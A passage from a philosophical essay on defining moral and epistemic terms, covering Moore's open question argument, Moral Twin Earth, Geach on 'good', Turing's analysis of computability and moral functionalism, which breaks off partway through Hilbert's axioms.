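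A defender might object that a rule can be serious without winning conflicts with other rules. But we can add a conflict to the funeral example. Suppose someone has stolen your clothes, and you take a stranger's coat without asking so as not to arrive naked. Many people would do the same and approve of it. The defender can answer that taking the coat was morally permissible because sparing the mourners is itself a moral matter. But if the defender says this only because the rule about clothes won, then winning decides which rules count as moral, and no case could refute the definition.

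Hare proposed that moral rules are *universal*. They apply to everyone who fits a general description, which can be as specific as "people with four left-handed grandparents", but they cannot name an individual such as Smith. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued against this condition in *What Morality Is Not* (1957), using the case of a pupil of Jean-Paul Sartre's. During the Second World War, the pupil had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. He could conclude "I ought to stay" without thinking that every son in his position ought to stay.

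MacIntyre considers the reply that the pupil has a problem only because he already accepts universal rules, such as that children should look after their parents. But these rules conflict in his case, so they do not settle the question. He needs a further judgement, which need not be universal. Hare's supporters can call this a decision instead of a moral judgement, but they would need a reason other than that their definition requires it.

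Turiel made universality part of an experimental test. If a child said it was wrong to push someone off a swing, the researcher asked whether it would also be wrong in another school, and if the head teacher allowed it. Children typically said yes about acts like pushing and no about breaches of school convention. Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues suspected that this result depended on playground examples, so in 2007 they asked about adult ones. Many participants thought whipping a drunken sailor is unacceptable now but was acceptable 300 years ago.

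The sailor is a counterexample to Turiel's version of universality, which concerns other times and places. He is a weaker counterexample to Hare's version. Someone might think that whipping was acceptable because captains then had no other way to keep order at sea, and that it would be acceptable wherever that was true. This is a universal rule in Hare's sense, even if it is a bad one.

Turiel also expected people to justify their moral judgements by appeal to harm, justice or rights. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described harmless but offensive acts, such as washing a toilet bowl with the national flag, to people in Brazil and the United States. Participants of low social and economic status agreed that these acts harmed nobody, but still judged them wrong, in other places too and whatever the authorities said.

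One way to keep harm in the definition is to count an insult to the nation as a harm. In *What We Do When We Define Morality* (2023), the psychologist Audun Dahl explains the danger of such moves by discussing Kurt Gray's theory that moral judgement is based on perceived harm. Gray and his colleagues count almost any bad effect on almost anything as harm, including effects on dead souls and the natural environment. If "moral judgement" also covered every judgement of right and wrong, the theory would amount to little more than the claim that people condemn an act only if they think something bad might come of it.

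### A definition by guilt and resentment

Hooker (2017), in *What Makes a Judgement a Moral Judgement*, considers several other marks of moral judgement before offering his own definition. He denies that a moral judgement must involve concern for others. It can be a moral judgement that you should not do what is incompatible with your self-respect, or, arguably, that it is wrong to destroy a beautiful tree that nobody will ever see again. He also rejects motivation as a necessary mark, because someone exhausted or disillusioned can judge that an act is wrong and feel no urge to avoid it.

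Defining "moral" by guilt and resentment looks more promising. People have cause to resent you for breaking a promise to them, but not for wasting a Saturday on cartoons, though they may criticise you for it. Hooker found two exceptions. First, consequentialists judge acts by their results, and some judge resentment the same way, so they can call an act wrong and deny that anyone should resent it. Second, the judgement that an act's painfulness counts against it is moral, but it implies nothing about guilt, since other considerations may outweigh the pain.

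Hooker therefore proposes that a judgement is moral if and only if it belongs to a group of judgements *some* of which imply that guilt, resentment or indignation is appropriate. He says that judgements about etiquette, law and self-interest belong to groups in which no judgement implies this.

This definition covers all his examples, but it depends on what counts as a "group". If "judgements about how to behave" is one group, then a judgement about which fork to use belongs to it along with judgements about murder, and so counts as moral. To exclude the judgement about forks, one must already have separated moral judgements from those of etiquette, which is what the definition was supposed to make possible. Hooker gives examples of groups, but no rule for deciding what belongs in one.

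### Defining "moral" for the purposes of psychology

Dahl thinks that psychologists still need an explicit definition. If two researchers mean different things by "morality" and neither says so, they can argue for years about a difference that is only verbal. Haidt, for example, accused liberal colleagues of narrowing morality to harm and fairness. But Haidt and Turiel agree that people care about clothing, food and gender roles, and disagree only about whether to call the rules on these matters moral.

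In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, Dahl finds difficulties in four common ways of defining morality. If researchers go by what people call moral, then whatever any person or group labels moral would be so. If they define morality by its function, such as making cooperation possible, they may have to see an act's consequences before they know whether it falls within their subject. If they define it as what is really right, they need to know what is right, and psychologists have no special tools for finding that out. If they include every judgement of right and wrong, they depart from everyday usage.

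His own definition covers obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, and the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that come from them. He does not claim that it is the only correct one, and he compares "moral" to "fish", which has a popular sense and a narrower scientific one. If his definition were meant to describe ordinary usage, people who condemn washing a toilet with the flag simply because it is disrespectful would be an obvious counterexample. As a definition for research, it only has to be clear and useful.

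This freedom has a drawback. Stich points out that if researchers stipulate what "moral judgement" means and then find that young children make moral judgements, they have learned nothing about whether children make moral judgements in the ordinary sense. Dahl asks that a scientific definition overlap sufficiently with everyday use, and what we can learn from a finding about morality as ordinary people understand it depends on that overlap.

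Ordinary use of "moral" may vary too much to provide a fixed standard for testing definitions. Stich reports a study in which Levine and colleagues asked Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans to sort a long list of judgements into moral and non-moral ones. The groups differed strikingly in which judgements they counted as moral.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley have a more basic doubt, about whether all moral judgements share a feature that other judgements lack. In *Are moral judgments unified?* they consider content, how the judgements feel, force, form, function and brain mechanisms, and conclude that none of these unifies moral judgement. In *The Disunity of Morality*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2016) compares morality to memory. Psychologists once treated memory as one thing, but they now separately study how people remember facts,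 events and skills such as riding a bike.

This doubt makes the class Dahl defines less useful, but it does not refute the definition, because one can define a class clearly even if its members have little else in common. Biologists who know that something is a mammal can predict a great deal about it, but if Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, researchers cannot expect a finding about one moral judgement to hold for the rest. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley recommend studying smaller, carefully defined groups. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Reply to Dahl (2023)*, also warn against letting premature definitions constrain research on moral content, which they describe as varied.

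### Moore's open question

Counterexamples are less effective against definitions of "good", because the people who offer the definitions often accept the consequences. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant". A sadist enjoys his victim's pain, and most people deny that his enjoyment is good. A *hedonist*, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can reply that the enjoyment is good and that the scene as a whole is bad only because of the victim's pain. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) does not depend on a verdict about any such case:

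1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then "Is pleasure good?" asks the same thing as "Is pleasure pleasant?"
3. Nobody who understands "Is pleasure pleasant?" can doubt that the answer is yes.
4. Someone who understands "Is pleasure good?" can sensibly doubt the answer, even if it is in fact yes.
5. So the two questions differ in meaning, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".
6. The same reasoning works for anything else that someone puts in place of "pleasant".
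7. Therefore no definition of "good" in other terms is correct.

A question of the kind described in step 4 is called *open*, which gave the argument its name.

Moore also applied the argument to a more complicated definition, that good things are those we desire to desire. Some people wish they felt more like exercising. They desire to desire exercise, so by this definition exercise is good. But they can also ask whether it is good to desire to desire exercise, and this question is as easy to understand as whether exercise is good. Replacing "good" with its definition turns the question into "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire exercise?" Moore observes that nobody who asks the original question has anything so complicated in mind.

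Elsewhere in the book Moore uses an older argument, that hedonists who define "good" as "pleasant" can no longer recommend pleasure by calling it good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy*, he probably took it from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and a version goes back to Ralph Cudworth in the seventeenth century. This older argument works only against people who use their definition to give advice, whereas Moore's own open question argument applies to any definition of "good".

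Shackel (2021) reads Moore's reasoning as an argument by elimination. "Good" must stand for something complex, nothing, or something simple. Moore uses open questions to rule out the first two possibilities, and concludes that goodness is simple and therefore indefinable, like yellow.

Moore accepts that all good things might share some other feature. He expects that someone can find a true statement of the form "such things are good, and they alone are good", and calls this a definition of *the good*. Such a definition would pick out exactly the good things, as "the first President of the United States" picks out Washington. But Moore rules out a definition that gives the meaning of "good".

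### Does Moore assume his conclusion?

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question. Moore accused people who define "good" of the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of confusing goodness with some other property. But his opponents say that there is only one property, with two names. They have confused two properties only if their definition is wrong, so Moore cannot use the accusation to show that it is wrong. Hedonists can make the same complaint about step 4. If "good" means "pleasant", the question whether pleasure is good seems open only to people who have not thought hard enough about what they mean.

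Moore has a partial answer. Step 4 rests on the easily observed fact that people who speak English well and know what pleasure is still argue about whether it is good. Hedonists who define "good" as "pleasant" have to explain why none of these people notice that they are asking whether pleasure is pleasant. This is evidence against the definition, but not a proof.

Step 6 is weaker still. Moore invites readers to "try this experiment with each suggested definition in succession", but they can only try it on definitions that someone has already suggested. Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases at least derives a counterexample from the form of a definition. Moore gives no such derivation, so his conclusion about all definitions is a generalisation from the ones he tried.

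MacIntyre later adapted the argument to "moral". In *MacIntyre On Defining Morality*, Frankena (1958) pointed out that this version, if sound, would count against every definition of "moral". One can sensibly ask whether a rule about harm, or a rule that a group treats as overriding, is really a moral rule. The argument would not apply to Dahl's definition, because he does not claim to report what the word already means.

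### Correct definitions that leave open questions

The next objection is that Moore's reasoning would also refute definitions that are plainly correct. A circle is the set of all points in a plane at a given distance from a centre. A child who learns to recognise circles before hearing this definition may sensibly wonder whether all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre, but not whether a circle is a circle. Steps 2 to 5 would then imply that "circle" does not mean what geometers say it means.

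This is a case of the *paradox of analysis*, which C. H. Langford named in 1942 when discussing Moore's work. If an analysis is correct, its two sides mean the same, so it seems as uninformative as "a brother is a brother". If it is informative, its two sides seem to differ in meaning, so it seems incorrect. Yet "a brother is a male sibling" is correct, and someone could learn something from it, so at least one step in the paradox must be wrong. An obvious candidate is the assumption that anyone who understands two expressions with the same meaning can see at once that they do. Moore needs this assumption in step 5 to infer a difference in meaning from a difference in openness.

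A supporter of Moore can reply that the child stops doubting the definition of a circle after drawing a few with compasses, whereas people have argued for centuries about whether pleasure is good. This difference is real, but it makes Moore's argument a matter of degree, since a complicated analysis might take a long time to become convincing. In 1989 the American philosopher David Lewis argued that values are what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions, a definition related to Moore's own example. He held that such an analysis can be correct without being obvious. Moore's test is weak evidence against a definition of this kind until people have had time to think it through.

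Even if Moore is right about meaning, it does not follow that goodness is a separate property. Before the 1780s, nobody knew that water was a compound, and a chemist could sensibly ask whether it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Water was H₂O even though the word "water" did not mean "H₂O". In the same way, goodness might turn out to be pleasure, or whatever satisfies human needs, although "good" doesn't mean either.

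This is a serious problem for Moore, because he says he is interested in the "object or idea" that the word stands for, not in how people use it. Steps 1 to 5 concern the meanings of questions, and the example of water shows that two expressions with different meanings can stand for the same thing. Someone who wants only an intensionally adequate definition of "good", one with no possible counterexamples, can therefore accept steps 1 to 5 and keep looking for one.

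### Moral Twin Earth

Supporters of this comparison have to explain how "good" can refer to a property that its users cannot identify. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that the word works much as "water" does. "Water" refers to H₂O because that is the substance people were responding to when they used the word. On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it, and moral inquiry can discover which property that is.

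Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water isn't H₂O", both are right about their own liquid, and they don't disagree.

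On Horgan and Timmons's *Moral Twin Earth*, people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or criticise each other. But a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose that our use of "right" follows whatever has the best results, while theirs follows certain duties, such as keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good. If "right" worked like "water", it would refer to one property here and another there. A visitor from Earth who said "it is right to break this promise" and a local who said "it is not right" would then not be disagreeing, because they would be talking about different properties.

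That seems wrong, because the visitor and the local disagree about whether to break the promise, and telling them that they mean different things by "right" would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not get its reference the way "water" does. They also raise a new open question, since people could know exactly which property regulates their use of "good" and still ask whether things with that property are good.

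Their argument depends on the judgement that the visitor and the local, in an imagined conversation, disagree about what is right. Perhaps they only have conflicting plans, and we mistake this for a disagreement. Two people who both want the last seat on a bus are in conflict, but they need not disagree about any fact. The reply has some force, but the visitor and the local give each other reasons and try to show each other to be mistaken, which people competing for a seat don't do.

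The argument also does not apply to other theories of reference. One could tie "good" to its whole role in moral thinking, including its use in deciding what to do, as Frank Jackson does when he defines moral terms through the network of beliefs people hold about them. Nor does the argument support Moore's view that goodness is a simple property. Horgan and Timmons hold that describing things is not the main function of moral judgements.

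### Good what?

All of these arguments treat "good" as the name of one property that pleasure, kindness and knives either have or lack. The British philosopher Peter Geach rejected this assumption in *Good and Evil* (1956) by comparing adjectives like "red" with adjectives like "big". A red car is red and is a car, and since cars are vehicles, it is also a red vehicle. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal, so "big flea" does not split into "big" and "flea" in the same way. To know whether something is big, we have to know what kind of thing we are judging it as.

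The meaning of "good", like that of "big", depends on the noun it modifies. Every burglar is a person, but a good burglar need not be a good person. Geach concludes that there is no such thing as being simply good, and that the term to define is "good F", where F stands for a kind of thing.

This removes some of the mystery from Moore's open question. "Is pleasure good?" may seem impossible to settle partly because it is incomplete, like "Is thirty centimetres big?" Once we supply a suitable F, the question can close. If a knife cuts well, stays sharp, and is safe and comfortable to hold, it is hard to see what someone could mean by asking whether it is a good knife. Moore's argument therefore seems not to apply to "good knife".

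An exact general definition of "good F" is still hard to find. A big F is roughly one that is bigger than most Fs, but a good F can't be defined as one that is better than most Fs, because the best apple in a rotten barrel may still be a bad apple. In *The Knowledge of Good*, the American philosopher Robert S. Hartman (2002) took goodness to be complete fulfilment of a concept or standard. This works well for a knife, because the concept includes a purpose. But a toothache can have every feature in the concept of a toothache, including throbbing pain, and nobody would call it good, though a dentist might call it a good example for students. Hartman's defenders can say that the toothache fails a different standard, that of a comfortable mouth, but they then need to explain which standard applies to which thing, and why.

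Geach's account is hardest to apply to the kinds that matter most in ethics. We know what makes a good knife because we know what knives are for, but people disagree about whether human beings are for anything. Geach, who followed Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, believed that human beings have ends by nature, which would supply the standard. Someone who rejects this can still ask whether a brave, loyal and obedient person is a good person, so the open question returns.

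"Good" also applies to states of affairs, as when someone says it is good that fewer children fall ill. Geach thought that "event", like "thing", is too empty a word to set any standard, so he would not accept "a good event" as it stands. His followers can often replace such a claim with one about what is good *for* someone, in this case that being well is good for the children. Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who could wait and have a different child later is a problem for this approach. It seems better that she should wait, but waiting is not better for the child she would have had at fourteen. It is better for the later child only if existing can be better for someone than never having existed.

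## The view that an exact definition is still the right aim

Most philosophers still see value in defining their terms. The organisers of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers which methods they thought most useful or important, and let them choose several. Conceptual analysis ranked first of the seven methods listed, with 70.9% of respondents accepting it or leaning towards it and 11.6% rejecting it. On knowledge, 23.6% favoured justified true belief (JTB), the definition that Gettier is supposed to have refuted, while 32.2% favoured some other analysis and 30.6% favoured no analysis. So more than half think that knowledge has an analysis.

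The organisers emailed the survey to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, they included all regular members of philosophy departments that teach a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. In other countries they included only philosophers who had published in English. The question about knowledge went to a random sixth of respondents, and others could choose to answer it, so many of its roughly 1,025 answers came from volunteers. More than half of the 1,785 respondents worked in the US, and 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the one most associated with conceptual analysis. The figures therefore probably overstate support for conceptual analysis among philosophers worldwide. Someone can also find analysis useful without expecting it to produce an exact definition.

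### A definition that worked

People who expect exact definitions can point to a precedent in logic. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of calculating by following a procedure. They pictured a clerk with pencil and paper who applies fixed rules, without any ingenuity, and reaches the answer after a finite number of steps, as in long division. This idea was good enough for showing that a procedure existed, because they could write the procedure down. To prove that *no* procedure could solve a certain problem, they had to know exactly what counted as a procedure.

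The British mathematician Alan Turing answered this question in 1936, with what we now call Turing machines. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, stresses that these were not designs for computing machines. They were models of a man writing on paper at a desk. When Turing writes "the computer", he means this man. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, reprint the passage in which he turns the clerk into a machine:

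1. The clerk writes symbols on paper, which we can imagine divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. He could manage without the second dimension, so the paper can be a tape one square wide.
2. He uses a finite number of different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
3. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
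4. He has a finite number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, he would confuse some of them. This costs him little, since he can write more on the tape instead of keeping it in his head.
5. In the simplest possible step, he changes at most one symbol or shifts his attention by a limited number of squares, and perhaps changes his state of mind.
6. His state of mind and the symbols in front of him determine his next step.

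A machine can do everything on this list if it has one internal setting for each of the clerk's states of mind. For example, to add 1 to a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, the machine starts at the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit to their left to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

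"State of mind" is the least clear term in the argument, and Turing shows how to do without it. The clerk could stop after every step, leave a note with instructions for continuing, and forget the work. When he came back, he would follow the note to take one more step and write the next note. The notes would then replace his states of mind.

According to Turing's analysis, a clerk can calculate something by following a procedure if and only if a Turing machine can calculate it. Since 1936 nobody has found a counterexample in either direction.

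Turing knew he could not prove that his definition matched the original idea, because that idea was informal. He wrote that all arguments for the match were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". As further evidence, he proved that his definition covered exactly the same functions as one the American logician Alonzo Church had just proposed, which used formulas instead of clerks. Emil Post, another American, had not seen Turing's paper when he described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking them, erasing marks and checking whether a box is marked. His definition agreed with Church's, as he had expected.

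The simplest explanation for this agreement is that the informal idea already had an exact boundary. If the idea had been vague, people who made it exact in different ways should have drawn the boundary in different places, as hikers would if you asked each of them to mark where a hill begins. Post did know Church's work, however, so his definition was not wholly independent. He also objected to calling Church's proposal a definition, because this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He regarded the proposal as a hypothesis about what human beings can calculate, which further success might turn into a natural law.

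Church, Turing and Post all ignored limits on time and paper, so a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe counts as one the clerk can do. If a procedure has to be something a person could actually finish, the definition has plenty of counterexamples, so it is exact only for what a clerk could do in principle.

To match this success, "good" would need, among other things, a stock of clear cases. It has these, since almost everyone agrees that it is good when a child recovers from an illness. It would also need a set of general facts that everyone accepts once somebody points them out, and that together fix the boundary, as the limits of the clerk's eyes and memory did for Turing. Moral philosophers have proposed such principles, for instance that nothing can be good unless it makes a difference to someone's experience, but each has philosophers who reject it.

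The last requirement is that independent definitions agree. Derek Parfit came closest to showing this in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that the best versions of three rival theories condemn the same acts. The three were Kant's ethics, the view that wrong acts break principles nobody could reasonably reject, and the view that judges rules by their results. Church's and Turing's definitions of computability agreed without adjustment, but Parfit had to revise the theories before they agreed, and many of their supporters rejected the revisions.

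### What failed definitions teach

Even a definition that fails can teach something. *Post-Gettier Epistemology* (2019), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of Philosophy, 1945–2015*, responds to the complaint that inventing ever cleverer counterexamples is just a contest to refute definitions. It argues that the failures force philosophers to think in original ways about the concept being defined, and that this happened most clearly with knowledge after 1963.

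A good counterexample works like a controlled experiment. Goldman's two lava cases differ only in where the lava came from, so if the traveller knows in one and not in the other, the lava's origin must matter to knowledge. Similarly, the fake-barn case suggests that a person's surroundings matter. The failure of each definition revealed a feature that later definitions had to account for.

Turri, in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, calls counterexamples "diagnostic tools", which can show that something is wrong with a definition without showing what. His diagnosis starts with a microwave oven. You put in a cup of water and press start, and the water boils. Now suppose the microwaves instead set fire to a badly insulated wire. The fire shuts down the part that produces the microwaves, then spreads to the cup and boils the water. The oven's power to boil water helped cause the result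 both times, but the *microwave* boiled the water only the first time. In Turri's terms, only the first result *manifests* the oven's power.

Gettier cases have the same structure, in which good luck cancels out bad. Turri therefore proposes that knowledge is true belief that manifests the person's intellectual powers. If those powers also justify the belief, then the definition of knowledge as justified true belief had all the right parts and only left out how they fit together. This would explain why the definition attracted so many people and why it fails where it does.

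Turri's explanation is better than a patch designed only to exclude Gettier cases, because it depends on a distinction people already draw when they talk about ovens and breaking glass. Like Sosa's similar definition, it still leaves the barn case unsettled. Someone who thinks knowledge has no exact definition can learn the same lessons from the same cases. Those lessons are a good reason to keep proposing definitions, but little reason to expect one to succeed.

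### When a theory should outweigh a case

Some philosophers go further and deny that a counterexample always defeats a definition. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, compares ethics with epistemology. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, which implies that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right. Critics count this against utilitarianism, but few think it settles the debate, and utilitarians reply that the punishment only *seems* wrong. Epistemologists, by contrast, usually drop a definition of knowledge as soon as one case goes against it. Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake.

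Judgements about cases sometimes mislead us about our own words. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that an innocent act like scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, and it does sound odd to say that someone scratched his head voluntarily. Paul Grice, also of Oxford, explained the oddness differently. We mention that an act was voluntary only when there is some reason to, usually because the act looks suspicious. The statement that someone scratched his head voluntarily is therefore misleading but true.

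Weatherson proposes four tests for a definition, and the correct one is whichever does best on balance:

1. It should fit our judgements about cases. Each counterexample counts against it, but a weak judgement or a fantastic case counts for less, and so does a judgement that we can explain away as Grice did. A definition that clashed with nearly all our judgements would simply be false. An example is "X knows that *p* if and only if X exists and *p* is true".
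2. Its consequences should be acceptable. Suppose we defined a good decision as one that fits *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. People choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. A decision could then be good under one description and bad under another, which is unacceptable however many single cases the definition gets right.
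3. It should pick out something that matters for our theories, in terms that matter too. This is why biologists define "fish" in a way that leaves out whales.
4. It should be simple.

JTB does badly on the first test because of Gettier cases. Weatherson argues that it does better than its rivals on the other three tests, since it has only three conditions and each of them matters well beyond the theory of knowledge. These advantages might make it the best theory overall.

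An obvious objection is that people who started to call Gettier cases knowledge would only be changing the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies that people who used to call whales fish were saying something false, even though that was how they used the word "fish". He explains this with a theory of meaning from David Lewis, on which a word stands for the property that best combines fitting how people use the word with being *natural*, meaning that the things that have the property really do belong together. If JTB is the only fairly natural property anywhere near our use of "know", then "know" means JTB, and we are all wrong about Gettier cases. On this view, the failure of so many attempts to repair the definition is evidence for the original, because it suggests that there is no better meaning nearby.

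Weatherson says only that JTB might win, and that this is perhaps unlikely. He also reports an objection from the epistemologist Peter Klein, who divides justified true beliefs into those whose justification is connected with their truth and those that are justified and true by coincidence. Klein suggests that the two kinds no more belong in one class than whales and cod do. If so, JTB does not pick out a natural property, and it loses its main advantage. Weatherson finds this argument plausible and approves of its method, because it uses Gettier cases to show something about the definition as a whole instead of treating the verdict on one case as final.

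Turri objects that, even by Weatherson's own tests, JTB does worse than Klein's definition, on which knowledge is justified true belief whose justification is undefeated. Klein's definition gives the expected result in the standard Gettier cases, so it does better on the first test. It also connects knowledge with everything that JTB does, and with defeat as well, so it shows more of how knowledge is related to other important things. It is only slightly less simple than JTB.

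The margin is smaller than Turri suggests, because the undefeated condition has counterexamples of its own, such as the dean who has gone insane. But his objection shows that Weatherson's proposal lacks weights for its four tests. Without them, we cannot say whether avoiding a counterexample justifies the loss of simplicity from adding a condition, and two people could apply all four tests carefully and choose different definitions.

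The comparison with utilitarianism is also limited, because a utilitarian can claim to have found out which acts are right without claiming that "right" *means* "producing the most well-being". Moore similarly separated the question of which things are good from the definition of "good". Someone who offers justified true belief as an analysis of the concept of knowledge is claiming more, so a mismatch with how people apply the concept is a stronger objection.

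McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, uses a similar distinction to defend JTB in another way. He accepts that people in Gettier cases don't know, but he thinks JTB is still a good theory of knowledge because it identifies the main elements of actual knowledge, much as a chemist's theory of water describes actual water and not every liquid we might imagine. This makes JTB hard to refute, but it gives up the claim to cover every possible case, which was the kind of exactness philosophers wanted from it.

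### Defining several words at once

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, think that the debate about utilitarianism shows how to define moral words. Suppose utilitarians answered every objection by convincing us, on careful reflection, that it is sometimes right to punish the innocent, that we must always do what is best, and that their theory gives moral beliefs the right connection with motivation. Nobody could then ask them for anything more. Jackson and Pettit infer that moral words get their meaning from the beliefs this debate is about.

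They sort these beliefs, which other philosophers call truisms or platitudes, into three kinds. Some lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong". Some connect moral words with each other, such as "what is best is always permissible". The rest connect moral beliefs with behaviour, such as the belief that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

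A definition built from such truisms looks circular, because the truisms about "right" use "good" and the truisms about "good" use "right". Words about the mind raise the same problem. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, give the example of the belief that it is raining. This belief makes people take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so we cannot say what the belief does without mentioning a desire. David Lewis had found a way round this for words about the mind, which was to define them all together. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 work in a similar way. Each contains both unknowns, but together they fix *x* as 6 and *y* as 4.

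A toy example with three crude truisms shows how this works for moral words:

1. An act is right if and only if it is both good and fair.
2. People usually praise those who do good acts.
3. People usually praise those who do fair acts.

We now replace "right", "good" and "fair" with the variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and say that some properties are related in the way that the truisms describe. An act *y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ such that:

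- *y* has *x*₁;
- an act has *x*₁ if and only if it has both *x*₂ and *x*₃;
- people usually praise those whose acts have *x*₂;
- people usually praise those whose acts have *x*₃.

To define "good", we change the first line to "*y* has *x*₂", and to define "fair", we change it to "*y* has *x*₃". None of the three moral words appears in the definitions, so they are no longer circular. Jackson and Pettit's own version has the same form, but it covers all the moral words and uses a very long list of truisms.

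In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith described a difficulty with this method that he called the *permutation problem*. Suppose that someone divides a cake into equal shares, not knowing that it is poisoned. The division is fair, but it is not good. Now let *x*₂ be fairness and *x*₃ be goodness, the reverse of what we intended. All three truisms still hold, because they treat *x*₂ and *x*₃ alike. The division has *x*₂, so by our definition it is good. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *xy* = 24 have the same defect, since they don't determine which of *x* and *y* is 6 and which is 4.

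We could require that only one set of properties fit the truisms. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, explains that Lewis's method does require this. ("Canberra Plan" is a nickname for the programme of defining words by their place in a set of truisms, after the city where Jackson taught.) But in our example more than one set fits, so under this requirement "good" and "fair" would stand for nothing, and no act would be good or fair.

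Smith first noticed the problem when considering colours. One truism is that orange is more like red than like blue. If we remove the colour words from a list of such truisms, only a pattern of similarities remains, and the colours might fit that pattern just as well if each moved one place round the colour wheel.

We can remove the ambiguity by adding truisms that lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones, such as "relieving someone's pain is good". Fairness can then no longer take the place of goodness, because giving the last painkiller to a friend who jumped the queue relieves pain but isn't fair. So a definition of this kind may still succeed despite Smith's problem, but it depends on truisms about which particular acts are good, fair or right.

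Those are the truisms that people disagree about most. Robinson imagines two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia. One says it is always wrong, because his concept of what is right is based on the sanctity of human life. The other says it is often right, because her concept is based on well-being, suffering and autonomy. If each person's own truisms fixed the meaning of "right", the two would mean different things by the word and would not be disagreeing. Moral Twin Earth raised the same problem for Boyd.

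Jackson answers that the truisms that count are those of *mature folk morality*, the moral beliefs people would end up with after enough debate and critical reflection. Robinson replies that debate could lead people to the wrong beliefs. Jackson would then have to say which kinds of debate count as proper, and to show that people today are already committed to that standard. Even if he can do both, we can't yet write out the definition, because nobody knows what mature folk morality will contain.

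Smith's own 1994 definition was shorter because he did not try to remove every word about reasons. He proposed that a right act is one we would want done if we were fully rational. Like Lewis, he was not worried by Moore's open question, because people learn to apply a word long before they can describe how they do so.

Jackson published a counterexample to Smith's account in 2024. A doctor, Jane, is treating a man for a serious disease that won't kill him. Drug B will very probably cure him partly. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she can't find out which is which. In fact A is the cure. Jackson thinks she ought to give B. But on Smith's account a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, and with those Jane would want to give A.

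Smith could accept that A is the right drug. But most conscientious doctors would give B, presumably because they believe it is right. Smith's definition can't explain this belief, because Jane knows that B is the one drug she would certainly not want to give if she had all the facts. Jackson suggests dropping the requirement of full information and keeping the rest. He treats his counterexample as a reason to repair the definition, as epistemologists did after Gettier.

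In the same issue, Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) offers new definitions. An act is wrong if there is a decisive moral reason not to do it, obligatory if there is a decisive moral reason to do it, and permissible if it is not wrong. Smith no longer insists that philosophers who define moral words differently have misunderstood their own concepts, since ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. The moral reasons in his definitions are reasons to help other people and not to interfere with them, and he says their limits are vague. He thinks that further philosophy could make these limits more definite, but that people would probably still have to settle some of them by agreeing on social rules.

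## The view that the words should be left undefined and described by their laws

The philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey who favoured no analysis of knowledge have a precedent in mathematics, where some words are also left undefined. Every definition uses other words, so anyone who keeps defining the words in each new definition must eventually go round in a circle or stop at an undefined word. Logicians call a term that a theory uses without defining it a *primitive*.

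People must then learn what a primitive means in some other way. Sereni, in *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, traces the problem to Aristotle, who held that geometers define "triangle" but must assume that points exist. One solution is to show people examples. Russell thought that every chain of definitions ends in words people learn from examples, as children learn "yellow", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logic of definitions by example does not support so general a claim. A geometrical point cannot be shown this way, since it has no size. The other solution is to state laws that the term obeys.

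### Hilbert's points and Frege's watch

The German mathematician David Hilbert (1950), in *The Foundations of Geometry*, a book that grew out of his lectures of 1898–99, starts from "three distinct systems of things". He calls the things points, straight lines and planes, and never explains what any of them is. Instead he states axioms about them. Three of the axioms, simplified and restricted to a single plane, are:

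1. For any two points, there is exactly one line that both lie on.
2. At least two points lie on every line.
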